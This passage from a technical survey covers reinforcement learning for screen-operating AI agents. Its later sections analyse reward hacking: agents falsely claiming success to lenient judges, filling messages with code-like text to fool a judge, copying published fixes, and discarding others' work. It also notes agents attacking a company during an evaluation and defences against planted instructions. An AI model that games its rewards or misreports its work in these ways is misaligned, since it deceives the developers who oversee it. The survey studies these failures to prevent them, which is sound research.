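Both teams train mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. Qwen-CUA uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. Wang and colleagues say they picked GSPO because it is more stable for such models. The likely reason is that a small update can send a token through different parts of the network, making its probability jump. GSPO averages that jump with the rest of the attempt, while SAPO gives the token less weight without discarding it.

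The Qwen team considers the higher temperature for negative advantages important. Lowering one token's probability raises the probability of many others at once, which is more likely to destabilise training than raising one token's probability. But the two temperatures are so close that, at a ratio of 2, the weight is 0.79 for a positive advantage and 0.77 for a negative one. This small difference might add up over 1,000 updates, but it seems unlikely to explain much of the stability.

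### Why later teams dropped the value model

ByteDance compared PPO with GRPO before its main runs. PPO produced clearly higher rewards, with less fluctuation. Yet ComputerRL, CUA-Gym, Qwen-CUA and UI-Mate all use group-relative methods.

One reason may be that a value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory, and it needs its own training. These demands are large with hundreds of billions of parameters, particularly if the value model must be pre-trained before it is useful.

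The tasks also differ. ByteDance compared the methods on browsing tasks, many of them on public websites, where two attempts at a task may start from different states. This weakens comparisons within a group, whereas a value model estimates value from the agent's current state. ByteDance's rewards for these tasks also came from judge models, whose false positives are especially harmful under GRPO. Later teams mostly use resettable environments and executable checkers, which remove much of GRPO's disadvantage.

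The Qwen team also chooses tasks that suit group comparisons. Before each RL run, it makes eight trial attempts at every task and keeps the tasks with at least one success and one failure.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them against each other. ByteDance's evidence is preliminary. It consists of training rewards rather than scores on separate tasks, and it compares PPO with GRPO, not with GSPO or SAPO. A proper test would compare PPO with a pre-trained value model against one of the newer methods, using the same starting model, tasks, checkers and computing budget. Until someone runs one, the popularity of group-relative methods is better evidence that they are practical than that they assign credit well.

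### Cutting a long attempt into slices

A long attempt has too many screenshots to fit into the model's input. A sliding window keeps only the latest screenshots, which removes earlier states that explain later decisions and changes the input at every step. *Qwen-CUA* instead replaces the oldest ten screenshots with a line of text whenever the input would contain more than 20, and keeps the thoughts and actions from those steps.

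In an episode of 45 steps, the agent folds screenshots three times.

| Current step | Folded screenshots | Screenshots it can still see |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | None | 1 to the current one |
| 21–30 | 1–10 | 11 to the current one |
| 31–40 | 1–20 | 21 to the current one |
| 41–45 | 1–30 | 31 to the current one |

The number of visible screenshots falls from 20 to 11 at step 21, then grows back to 20 by step 30. During those ten steps, the beginning of the input doesn't change, so the server can reuse most of its earlier computation.

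Training turns the episode into several examples, called slices, by moving the same boundary forward. The schedule in the table would give four slices, but training moves the boundary every ten steps and limits each slice to 144,000 tokens, so the exact cuts can differ. In each slice, the loss covers only the agent's thoughts and actions in the active part, with the screenshots and folded history as context.

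Every slice receives the full final reward. If the agent exports the right file at step 45, the slice with steps 1–20 gets the same credit as the slice with the export. This is reasonable because the checker scores the final state, and a late failure doesn't mean the early steps should get less reward than the late ones. But slicing doesn't solve credit assignment. If the agent spent steps 5 to 15 in the wrong program and still succeeded, training reinforces those steps as much as the others.

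Long episodes also produce more slices than short ones. If every slice counted equally, a long failure would again outweigh a short success. The objective in *Qwen-CUA* prevents this by dividing each episode's total by its number of trained tokens. That brings back a weakness of the standard form of GRPO, in which each mistaken token in a long failure gets a weaker correction. Neighbouring slices also overlap, and it is unclear from the description whether training counts a step twice when it is active in both.

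### Rewarding progress along the way

Teams can also add information about individual steps, most simply by rewarding milestones. A checker for the PDF task might give 0.25 for opening the export window, 0.25 for entering the right name and 0.5 for the finished file. The failed attempt above would then earn 0.5 instead of 0, which would reduce the penalty on its good steps. Amazon AGI Lab recommends partial credit where the checker can measure intermediate progress.

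Milestone rewards can encourage an agent to do something other than finish the task. An agent that always opens the export window and types a name, but never saves, would get half the reward on every such task. If the checker rewarded the agent each time the window opened, the agent could get more reward by opening and closing it repeatedly than by finishing. A safer design rewards each milestone only once and keeps the total for milestones far below the reward for completion, as WildAWM does with its partial credit.

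*UI-Mate* describes a process reward that leaves the final score alone and changes only how training distributes it. The optional Process Credit Model uses a teacher model to examine the attempts:

1. The teacher extracts visible milestones from attempts that passed the checker. It merges equivalent ones and records alternative routes.
2. It matches each failed attempt to the closest valid route and labels each milestone as completed, attempted but failed, not attempted, or unnecessary on that route.
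3. It marks steps that made progress, caused an error, repaired one or added nothing. It also judges whether the agent or the environment was responsible for the failure.
4. Software turns these labels into weights that average 1 over an attempt, then selects which steps should contribute to training.

For the failed PDF attempt, suppose each step starts with an advantage of −0.5 and the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 1.5. If the selection leaves out the first three steps, their advantages become 0. The fourth step, clicking "Cancel", gets −1.0, and the fifth, falsely claiming to have finished, gets −0.75. In the successful attempt, the same method could leave out the click on "Print" and still credit the agent for closing the window.

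This limits the risk of rewarding apparent progress, because a step in a failed attempt can avoid a penalty but can't get positive credit. Some risk remains because the teacher's labels can be wrong. For example, Tencent's method reduces the penalty when the environment is partly responsible for a failure, so an agent might learn to make its failures look like a website's fault. A teacher that recognizes only the common routes may also undervalue a good step on an unusual one.

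The method needs at least one verified success to build its milestones. If every attempt at a task fails, Tencent uses ordinary outcome rewards, which then give the agent nothing to learn from. Process credit therefore gives more precise feedback on tasks the agent sometimes completes but, unlike partial credit, doesn't help with tasks it can't yet complete.

### Running thousands of computers

The final RL run in *Qwen-CUA* used 512 GPUs, half for updating the model and half for generating its outputs. Up to 2,000 virtual computers ran at once. Each of the 1,000 updates used up to 2,048 attempts and took roughly seven minutes, so the run took about five days. The score on separate validation tasks rose from 73.4% to 77.0% after 800 updates, then fell to 76.2% by the end. Qwen used these scores to choose the version from update 800, so the 3.6-point gain may be slightly too high.

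Lai and colleagues found that OSWorld's virtual machines froze and lost their network connections when many ran in parallel. They put smaller versions in containers, which isolate software on a shared server, and linked the servers into a cluster that can run several thousand virtual machines.

Some attempts fail for technical reasons, such as a server crash, and training on them as ordinary failures would penalize the agent for faults it didn't cause. The Qwen team starts 20 attempts at each task, removes invalid ones and keeps the first 16 that remain. If "first" means first to finish, this rule removes slow attempts more often than quick ones, and the slow ones may include the most difficult situations.

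Attempts also take very different amounts of time. If training waited for the slowest attempts, GPUs would sit idle. ByteDance therefore starts an update as soon as enough attempts have finished and leaves the others running for a later update. Tencent also trains asynchronously, but it compares attempts only if they come from the same version of the policy. It never cuts an attempt short to make a batch.

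Asynchronous training makes some data stale. Suppose an attempt begins with version 100 of the policy and reaches the trainer when it is at version 104. The updated policy might no longer choose the same actions, so the attempt is weaker evidence about how to improve it. Teams limit this in several ways:

- The Qwen team allows a lag of no more than four optimiser steps.
- Lai and colleagues limit how many attempts can wait for training and send new weights to the rollout machines after every update.
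- Tencent discards single tokens whose probability has changed too much, and also whole responses whose average ratio has drifted too far.

Even identical weights can give different probabilities, because teams usually generate attempts with one software system and train with another, and small rounding differences can add up. If every token were 0.1% more likely in one system, the probability of a 10,000-token attempt would differ by a factor of about 22,000, though real differences go in both directions and partly cancel. Amazon AGI Lab recommends matching the numerical precision of the two systems and correcting the remaining difference with probability ratios, capped so that a few extreme ratios can't dominate.

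Training on tasks that are too easy or too hard largely wastes the computers used to run them. A task that the agent completes 5% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of passing Qwen's eight-attempt test, but there is then a 44% chance that all 16 training attempts will fail. Amazon AGI Lab suggests concentrating on tasks with recent success rates of about 30% to 70%. Tencent instead shifts part of its budget to types of software where the agent does worse than average. It ignores types with many technical errors, since failures caused by a broken environment would otherwise be mistaken for poor performance by the agent.

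### Losing and restoring exploration

RL can only reinforce actions that the agent still tries. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

If an agent is equally likely to open any of four menus, its entropy is 1.39. If it opens one menu 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its entropy is 0.17. Low entropy is fine if the menu it usually opens is the right one, but otherwise the agent may need dozens of attempts to discover a better one.

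In ComputerRL, Lai and colleagues saw the success rate level off after a few hundred updates while entropy fell. They tried raising the clipping limit, as ByteDance does, and entropy fell less, but the agent improved much more slowly.

Their solution, Entropulse, inserts a round of supervised fine-tuning between two rounds of RL. The team saves every successful attempt from the first RL round, then trains the agent to imitate a random selection of them for each task. Because the attempts come from many earlier versions of the policy, they contain different ways of completing the same task. The team tested each stage on Qwen2.5-14B, using OSWorld's "workflow" category for tasks that span several applications.

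| Stage | OSWorld (%) | Workflow tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| Behaviour cloning | 31.9 | 10.8 |
| First round of RL | 42.0 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuning on its own successes | 41.5 | 18.9 |
| Second round of RL | 45.8 | 27.2 |

Fine-tuning left the overall score almost unchanged but raised entropy, and the next round of RL then improved the score, mostly on workflow tasks. More RL alone might have helped too, so the team also continued RL without the fine-tuning step. That run earned lower rewards, which supports the method, although training rewards are weaker evidence than benchmark scores. Restarting RL also replaced the reference model, which the agent is penalized for moving away from, but this happened in both runs and so doesn't explain the difference.

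The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* seems to contradict this, because entropy often rose during RL on browser tasks and games. ByteDance suggests that visually rich environments require an agent to keep exploring. But when it trained an agent that could also use terminal commands and other tools, entropy fell steadily while the training score improved.

That result fits ComputerRL better, because its agents combine clicks with programming interfaces that Lai and colleagues built for each application. A command usually has to be almost exactly right, so successful attempts push the policy towards a few precise sequences. But many clicks work anywhere inside a button. An agent trained to imitate clicks on the centre can spread them over the whole button during RL without losing reward. Its entropy would then rise, even if it opened the same menus in the same order every time.

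This explanation is untested, and the two projects also differ in their algorithms, tasks and starting models. A team could separate these causes by training one agent on the same tasks with and without tools, and measuring entropy separately for coordinates, commands and thoughts. Counting the different routes the agent takes in repeated attempts at a task would also measure exploration more directly than the entropy of all its tokens does.

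## How reward maximisation changes what the agent does

Reinforcement learning makes whatever actions came before a high reward more likely, whether or not the developer intended it. Suppose two attempts produce the right PDF, but one also overwrites another document. If the checker gives both a 1, GRPO gives both the same advantage. Overwriting documents can still become more or less common, but only if it happens to correlate with success or failure.

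According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, the policy optimises the reward as the developer implemented it, not the intent behind it. Reward hacking occurs when an agent gains reward in a way that doesn't accomplish what the task's author intended. The text cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which an implemented reward R is hackable if optimising it can raise E[R] while lowering E[R*], where R* is a reward that would capture what the developer wants. Most reward functions in practical use are hackable to some degree.

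### Learned habits and wanting reward

Training an agent to maximise reward does not necessarily give it the goal of getting reward. An agent that types a total into a spreadsheet instead of a formula may simply have a habit of typing totals. Reward can strengthen that habit during training even if the agent has no information that a checker exists.

A developer can easily show that training strengthens rewarded behaviour by measuring the behaviour before and after. To show that an agent pursues reward itself, a researcher would have to see it exploit flaws it had never practised on, or change its behaviour when told how an attempt will be scored. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment with coding agents that roughly matches the first of these two cases. The models went through RL on programming tasks with exploitable tests, then attempted new tasks whose tests contradict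 the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Some of the models had first gone through "character training", which teaches a model stated rules or values, but this didn't prevent the cheating.

Hacking can therefore spread beyond the tasks on which training rewarded it. The experiment doesn't show that the models wanted reward, because a general habit of making tests pass regardless of instructions would produce the same result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that agents which attacked a real company during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, though the evaluation did not test screen operation. Strengthened habits are enough to explain the changes that developers have measured so far in screen-operating agents.

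### Fewer steps and shorter thoughts

During RL on general website tasks, the agent in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* came to earn more reward with fewer steps and shorter thoughts at each step. ByteDance suggests that an agent makes progress on a screen mainly by acting, so once it can predict the right click, thinking longer doesn't increase its reward. The results from games support this, since the agent's thoughts grew longer whenever it reached a harder level and shrank again as it mastered the level.

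The rewards may also have directly encouraged shorter attempts. ByteDance penalised length in some scenarios to stop agents from continuing forever, but the report doesn't specify which ones. Although the agent's attempts became shorter after RL, its OSWorld score still rose when the team allowed it more steps.

Wang and colleagues saw a different kind of shortening in CUA-Gym. Their 35-billion-parameter agent issued about one action per turn before RL. During training this rose to between 1.4 and 1.9, and trajectories became 33% to 45% shorter at the same level of performance. The reward did not explicitly encourage this, and the team attributes it to the limit on turns. If a task takes 60 actions and the limit is 50 turns, an agent that performs one action per turn runs out of turns and probably gets a low reward, while one that averages 1.5 can finish in 40 turns.

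The agent probably clicks about as often as before. At 1.4 to 1.9 actions per turn, the same actions fit into 29% to 47% fewer turns, which is close to the reduction the team measured. In the later attempts the team read, the agent grouped actions with predictable results, such as clicking "File", "Export" and "PDF" in a row, but not actions whose results depended on the network or on a dialog box it had to read first. This is what we would expect if careless grouping caused failures. A training run with a much higher turn limit would test the team's explanation, since it should remove most of the pressure to group actions.

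### What a human reviewer loses

An outcome reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the agent's explanation. Suppose an agent has to approve a supplier's invoice. Before RL, its thought might be "This supplier has sent two invoices. The second has the order number from the email, so I'll approve that one." After RL, it might just be "Click Approve." Both attempts get the same reward if the agent approves the right invoice. A reviewer can look up the order number given in the longer thought, but can't tell from the shorter one whether the agent compared the invoices or clicked the first button it found.

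A longer thought gives a reviewer specific reasons to check, which makes errors easier to find. However, the stated reasons may not be what determined the agent's actions, and they take time to read, since an attempt of 50 steps with 100 words each is 5,000 words long. Training probably preserves notes that the agent itself needs, such as a price it has to enter several screens later, because losing them would reduce its reward, but it has no such incentive to preserve reasons that only a reviewer needs.

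Grouping actions can also remove evidence. If the agent sends three clicks in one turn, its record may have no screenshot of the two screens in between. Developers can fix this with little effort by having the surrounding software save an image after every action, even if the model never receives it. To measure how much harder errors are to find when thoughts are shorter, they could plant the same errors in attempts from before and after RL and count how many of them reviewers find in each set.

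### When a false claim of success pays

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time when it makes an honest effort. A judge model always passes a finished task, but it also accepts 40% of false claims that the task is finished. An admission of failure earns 0. If the agent makes an honest effort with probability q and otherwise claims success without doing anything, its expected reward is

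J = 0.2q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 − 0.2q

The reward falls as q rises, so training favours the false claim. When 90% of attempts are honest, the average reward is 0.22. The average advantage is then −0.02 for honest attempts and +0.18 for false claims.

The shift starts slowly. If a single adjustable number z sets the honest share, with q = σ(z), the gradient is

dJ/dz = −0.2 × q(1 − q)

This is about 25 times stronger when half the attempts are false claims than when 1% are. A developer who checks only at the beginning could easily miss the problem.

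An agent can do better than either of these behaviours by trying the task and then claiming success whatever happened. It earns the reward for the 20% of attempts that succeed, plus 40% of the reward for the 80% that don't, so its average reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

| Behaviour | Tasks really done | Expected reward | Expected reward if a rejected claim costs 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims success without trying | 0% | 0.40 | −0.02 |
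| Tries and reports the result truthfully | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tries and always claims success | 20% | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The order of the first two rows reverses when the success rate of honest effort rises above the rate at which the judge accepts false claims. That can happen because the agent gets better at the task or because the judge gets stricter. But always claiming success still beats telling the truth, however skilled the agent is, as long as the judge accepts some false claims and rejected ones cost nothing. To change that, the developer has to make a rejected claim cost something. If the judge accepts a share a of false claims and a rejected one costs c, honesty after a failure pays when

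c > a / (1 − a)

The penalty has to exceed 0.67 at an acceptance rate of 40%, but only 0.11 at 10%. If the penalty is large, though, an agent that has finished the task but isn't sure may report failure.

Training can also fail to reach a better behaviour that would earn more reward. Suppose that practice would raise the success rate of honest attempts from 20% to 60%, while 40% of empty claims are rewarded. If training has already reduced honest attempts to 1%, a group of 16 attempts contains an honest success only about 3% of the time. The agent hardly practises, so it stays at 40%. An agent that tries before it claims success doesn't get stuck like this, because its real successes still earn more on average than its failures. It can become much better at its tasks while still falsely claiming success on the ones it fails.

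*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) shows that training with rewards can fail when the agent never tries the behaviour it needs to learn. Sahu and Pandey trained Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent, in a working imitation of the marketplace Fiverr. In one task, the agent had to order a logo design and stop, but it often carried on after placing the order and sometimes bought something else. They trained it with rewards alone on screens where it should have stopped. In all three training runs, it failed to issue the stop command on any of the test screens. The untrained agent had never tried stopping there, so there was nothing for the reward to strengthen. When they trained it to imitate a stronger model's stop command, it stopped on all the test screens.

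### Judges that training learns to fool

A fixed acceptance rate of 40% is an optimistic assumption, because training favours the outputs that the judge gets wrong. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, provides the clearest example among agents. It simulates a phone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar, which agents operate through tool calls instead of a screen. Its verifier compares each action that changes something with a list of correct actions, requiring an exact match for details such as an email's ID and using a language model to judge free text.

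The team used this verifier as the reward for RL. On search tasks, such as finding the contact with the most calendar events, the verifier scores only the agent's final message. The agent learned to fill this message with strings that looked like increasingly complex program code. In one example, it wrote that it had counted the events, then added a long series of nested conditions without ever naming a contact. The judge model could not evaluate such messages correctly and accepted them.

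The fix added a check of the message's style, the same for every task. In later experiments, it stopped this exploit and prevented further hacking. But it can't detect a wrong answer that is clearly written, so catching one still depends on the original judge. Search tasks were probably vulnerable because one piece of text decided the whole reward. On a task with several exact checks, fooling the language model would not have been enough.

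Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed the process over time in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge model scoring each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models, which were not used in training, checked the scores. The team took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check and measured how many of those credits all three stronger models rejected.

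| Judge used in training | Subject | Wrong credits early in training | Wrong credits later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% | No upward trend |
| | Science | 19–28% | No upward trend |

With the weaker judge, a growing share of the new reward came from the judge's mistakes. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended. These models wrote text rather than operating screens, but a judge that reads screenshots and an agent's closing message makes a similar kind of decision.

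A judge can also apply its criteria correctly and still reward the wrong thing. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, evaluator models that scored answers against the criteria rated it above the untrained model, while evaluators that compared the answers freely rated it below. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Most of the criteria required something to be present, so adding more claims could satisfy them.

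*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that Xiaomi was training to repair faults in public software projects. Some looked up the fix the project had already published and built their repair from it. Their repairs passed the tests, but the agents hadn't shown that they could work out a fix from the bug report. A computer-use agent with an open browser could do the same whenever someone has posted the answer to its task.

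### Stopping too late and too early

An agent can falsely claim success because it misread the screen, not only because RL taught it to. Holo3 made this mistake before Sahu and Pandey trained it. Asked to send a connection request with a note in an imitation of LinkedIn, it clicked "Send" with the note still empty and wrote in its reasoning that it had already typed the text. A developer can tell the two causes apart by checking whether false claims become more frequent during RL, especially on tasks where the judge accepts them.

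Training an agent to stop when a task is finished can also make it stop too early. After training that combined rewards with imitation, the agent issued the stop command on 97% of the test screens from the Fiverr task. Stopping was the right action on all of those screens, so an agent that always stopped would have scored 100%. When trained on only eight examples, the agent began to stop on some screens where the order wasn't finished.

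Their solution is to have a separate judge model check the screen when the agent tries to stop, and to let the agent stop only if the judge finds the task complete. This prevents most early stops if the judge is good, but it makes every attempt depend on the judge, and it doesn't help an agent that never tries to stop. In five full attempts at the Fiverr task, the trained and untrained agents each succeeded twice. The untrained agent happened not to place extra orders in those attempts. It failed because it didn't finish checking out, which learning to stop can't fix.

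### How strong is the evidence against hacking?

By contrast, the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes web tasks for which judge models supplied the reward. ByteDance inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of reward hacking. The team suggests that this is because completion of a computer task is more concrete than writing quality, so a model can judge it more objectively.

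That explanation is plausible because, if the task is to put a blue lamp in a shopping basket, the basket shows whether the agent did it. In their survey, Hu and colleagues also describe such rewards as easier to audit than preference labels, but they warn against assuming that the rewards are complete or impossible to game. ByteDance's benchmark results are better evidence than its inspection. During RL, the agent's score rose from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld and from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld. Both benchmarks use a program to check the state of the device, so getting better at persuading the judge wouldn't have raised these scores, and most of what the agent learned must have been real skill.

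A smaller amount of hacking could have gone unnoticed, though. The report doesn't give how many attempts people inspected or define "substantial". If inspectors look at 100 randomly chosen passed attempts and find no hacking, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Inspectors who see only the screenshots can also miss hacking that the judge missed.

ByteDance gives only one accuracy figure for its judge, based on 300 labelled attempts, so we can't tell whether the judge got worse as the agent changed. Froger and colleagues tested their repaired verifier on 450 labelled attempts. Of the attempts it passed, 99% were real successes, compared with 53% of those passed by a language model judging alone. But the attempts came from various models running the benchmark, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the verifier would be for an agent trained against it. In both cases,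 labelling a few hundred attempts from the start of RL and a few hundred from the end would be a much better test of whether accuracy falls during training.

### Side effects

A checker that examines only the final state can miss damage that is somewhere it doesn't inspect, or that the agent undid before the end. In the Fiverr task, a checker that tests only whether the right order exists would give full reward to an agent that also bought something else.

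RL can make such damage more common. Suppose a prompt appears to save changes to a document unrelated to the task. An agent that clicks "Don't save" completes the task 55% of the time, while one that saves the document completes it 50% of the time, because the extra steps sometimes go wrong. Training favours clicking "Don't save", even if that loses somebody's work every time.

Developers can compare the whole state of the machine before and after the agent attempts a task, and withhold the reward if anything changed that the task didn't require. This is fairly easy in mock applications, because the software can list every change. But on a real computer, many files change without the agent doing anything, so the developer has to decide which changes matter.

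Froger and colleagues go further and check every action that changes something. The agent may read and search freely, but its changes must match the list of correct ones, with no extras. If it puts an appointment on the wrong day and then moves it, the attempt fails even though the calendar ends up correct. This check catches temporary damage, but it also rejects good alternatives, such as sending a message through a different app from the one on the list.

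Strict checking of this kind also gives the agent no reason to repair a wrong change, because it can no longer earn the reward after making one. It might work better to give the full reward for a clean attempt, a smaller one if the agent repaired its mistakes, and none if damage remains. For a computer-use agent, the developer would also have to work out what each click changed, which is easiest if the applications keep a log.

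### Repairing the reward

ByteDance notes that agents often learn to use all the steps they are allowed, and suggests including a step budget in the reward. But a fixed penalty for each step can teach an agent to give up. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and a difficult task takes 50 steps with a 20% chance of success. Attempting the task then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the agent does better by stopping immediately. An attempt is worthwhile only if the penalty per step is less than 0.2 / 50 = 0.004.

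Penalising steps only in successful attempts avoids this, because trying then has an expected reward of 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. The penalty no longer limits failed attempts, so they still need a hard limit. *OpenReward* (2025) reports a related result for a judge model that uses search tools to evaluate long answers. The model searched too little when it was rewarded only for its final verdict. An extra reward for using tools made it search too much, until the team gave that reward only when the verdict was correct.

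To test checkers before training, Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote small checkers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short programs, added realistic bugs, and ran them on generated wrong answers. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. A simple search that kept and varied high-scoring answers then reached an average reward of 0.97 in arithmetic, though only 15% of its answers were correct. In 94 out of 100 trials, random attempts found a wrong arithmetic answer that the checker accepted within two tries, so an agent that makes thousands of attempts would almost certainly find one.

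*Hidden tests.* For the programs, Ray removed the false positives by no longer accepting printed text as a result and by adding tests that the program's author couldn't see. In a separate set of 20 programs, 16 were wrong. The buggy checker accepted all 16, while the checker with hidden tests rejected them and passed the four correct programs. Ray warns that stricter checkers can reject valid answers in unusual forms, although this didn't happen here. Changing the numbers behind a spreadsheet total is also a hidden test.

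Over many attempts, an agent can learn to pass a flawed hidden test without reading it, because the test still affects its reward. Tests written in advance also cover only mistakes that someone thought of, and few people would have thought of a message full of meaningless code. Froger and colleagues found this limit when they tested their verifier on altered versions of correct attempts.

Xiaomi's approach in *MiMo-V2.6* relies less on predicting shortcuts in advance. A "hack agent" searches the training environments for shortcuts, the team removes what it finds and restricts access, and the hack agent tries again. The team also adds training examples meant to discourage hacking before RL begins, and audits attempts throughout. However, a model that becomes more capable during training may discover shortcuts that the hack agent missed.

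*Measuring success separately.* Some flaws in the reward will survive all of this, so developers need a measure of success that never enters the reward. If the reward keeps rising while that measure levels off, the model has started to exploit those flaws. Running several strong judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a cheaper signal. They let the model write answers with the scoring criteria visible, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without them. This gap shrank while the model was really improving, and stopped shrinking or grew again when the model was mainly exploiting the weak judge. In all four training runs, the signal peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the independent judges' scores, so the team could have used it to decide roughly when to stop.

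Developers also need repeated runs to know whether a fix worked. Sahu and Pandey measured how much their results varied between training runs. They estimated that, with as much variation as they saw in their less reliable skills, a real improvement of 7.7 points would look like a loss in a single run 33% to 44% of the time. A drop in hacking after one retraining could also be due to this kind of variation.

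## Training agents to ask, stop and ignore planted instructions

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a flight to Zurich for the trade fair," and gives no date. A good agent looks for the date in the user's email and calendar, and asks the user if it isn't there. It lets the user log in to the airline's website and gets approval before it pays. Rewarding the agent for finishing the task doesn't teach it to take these steps, and can teach it to skip them.

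### How the reward has to change

The table shows the average reward for three behaviours under four training setups, assuming that five dates are plausible and that the agent completes the booking 90% of the time once it has settled on a date.

| Behaviour | No user, any date accepted | No user, right date required | Simulated user, right date required | The same, but paying without approval earns 0 |
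|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the date and pays | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Asks for the date and pays | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Asks for the date, gets approval and pays | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If there is no user to reply during training, an attempt ends when the agent asks its first question, so the agent learns not to ask. A stricter checker doesn't help, because a guess that is right one time in five still earns more reward on average than an unanswered question. With a simulated user, an agent making a booking can earn more by asking for a missing date, but not by asking for approval, because a checker that inspects only the finished booking doesn't detect whether the user agreed to it.

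To teach the agent to get approval, the developer has to score the path as well as the result. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, define a reward of this kind:

R = R_task × R_safe

R_task is the checker's score. R_safe is 1 if the agent took no forbidden step and 0 if it took one, even if it later undid the damage. The paper's forbidden steps include typing on a phishing page, and a developer could add paying without approval. The reward multiplies the two scores, so an agent that avoids every risk by doing nothing also gets 0. The simulated user should sometimes refuse, or the agent may learn to ask and then pay regardless of the answer.

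Logins and harmful requests need separate treatment. Many mock applications have no login page, so the agent never practises handing control to the user. A developer could add a login page, withhold the password and have the simulated user log in when the agent asks. For a harmful request, an ordinary checker would give a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, so the developer has to reward refusal instead.

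Even a well-designed reward can strengthen only behaviour that the agent sometimes tries, as the experiment with Holo3's stop command showed. Developers therefore often start with examples of the behaviour they want.

### Teaching the agent when to ask

An action such as CallUser() is useful only if the training data shows when to use it. Microsoft trained its first Fara model to stop at every "critical point", where the next step would be irreversible or need information from the user. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes a hotel booking in which the agent chooses the dates and stops when the form for personal details appears. This is cautious, but the user has to finish the booking.

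Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, trained the next version to ask and then continue. They classify each task by whether the user has given permission for the irreversible step, the details of the task and any personal information it requires. This makes eight cases, which call for different amounts of asking. Here are four of them, applied to the flight:

| What the user has supplied | What the agent should do |
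|---|---|
| Neither details nor permission | Ask for what is missing, then ask before paying |
| All details, but no permission | Fill in everything, then ask before paying |
| Permission, but no details | Ask for what is missing, then pay |
| All details and permission | Pay without asking anything |

GPT-5.4 generates the training examples by carrying out tasks while another model plays the user. A verifier rejects any trajectory that passes a critical point without approval. On live websites, a filter also ends attempts in which the agent asks about things like a real login or payment. Examples of completing such steps therefore come from six imitation applications, where a purchase costs nothing. The agents learn from these examples by supervised fine-tuning alone.

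Awadallah and colleagues report that the new models stop at critical points about as reliably as the first model, which was tested on 23 tasks. Their main benchmarks give little evidence of whether the agent's questions are useful, since every question gets the same canned instruction to continue without inventing information or passing a critical point. The team also reports smoother interactions in internal user studies, but gives no figures.

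*Qwen-CUA* trains the same skill with reinforcement learning, in tasks where a simulated user answers only when asked. The reward depends only on the final state, so an unnecessary question doesn't lower it unless it makes the agent run out of steps. An agent trained this way could ask for a date that is already in the calendar.

A small penalty for each question would correct this. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent scores 0.90 for finding the date in the calendar, 0.85 for asking and 0.18 for guessing. The penalty must stay below 0.72, or guessing becomes the better choice when the date isn't in the calendar. The main results for Qwen-CUA don't measure asking separately, so they don't show how well the agent learned when to ask.

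### What training does and what software enforces

Training makes an agent likely to ask but doesn't guarantee it, so developers put other safeguards around the model. The table combines information from OpenAI's *Introducing Operator research preview*, the announcement of its first computer-using agent, and the system card for a later version based on o3.

| Situation | Behaviour trained into the model | Safeguard around the model |
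|---|---|---|
| Sending an email or placing an order | Asks for approval | Sensitive websites require the user to watch |
| Entering a password or card number | Asks the user to take over | No screenshots while the user is in control |
| High-risk or harmful request | Declines, for example, a bank transaction | Usage limits make large-scale abuse harder |
| Instructions planted on a page | Resists them | A monitor reads the screen and can pause the agent |

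OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned the o3 version of Operator on additional examples of when to confirm and when to refuse, but Operator's prompt also contained rules for this. Under the copy Willison published in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the agent has to ask before the final step of a task with outside effects, but not before adding an item to a shopping cart. Since the prompt and the training both encourage confirmation, Operator's behaviour alone doesn't show how much the model learned from training. A prompt is also much easier to change than a trained model. Under the prompt in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), the agent has to inspect the available evidence before asking and bundle its questions.

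Google, by contrast, makes some safeguards optional. According to The Decoder, it trained Gemini 3.5 Flash to resist planted instructions, but lets business customers decide whether to require confirmation for sensitive actions and whether to stop a task automatically when the system detects an attack. Customers who use neither option rely more on the training.

Software can't enforce every rule by itself, because an action it receives, such as Click(854, 52), doesn't show that the button at that point is "Pay". It can recognise a website by its address and require supervision there. But it usually needs another model to read the screenshot and recognise a payment on an unfamiliar page, and that model can also be wrong. A sandbox isolates the agent's browser from the rest of the computer without needing to recognise the button, but it can't prevent a bad purchase inside that browser.

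### Refusals and safe detours

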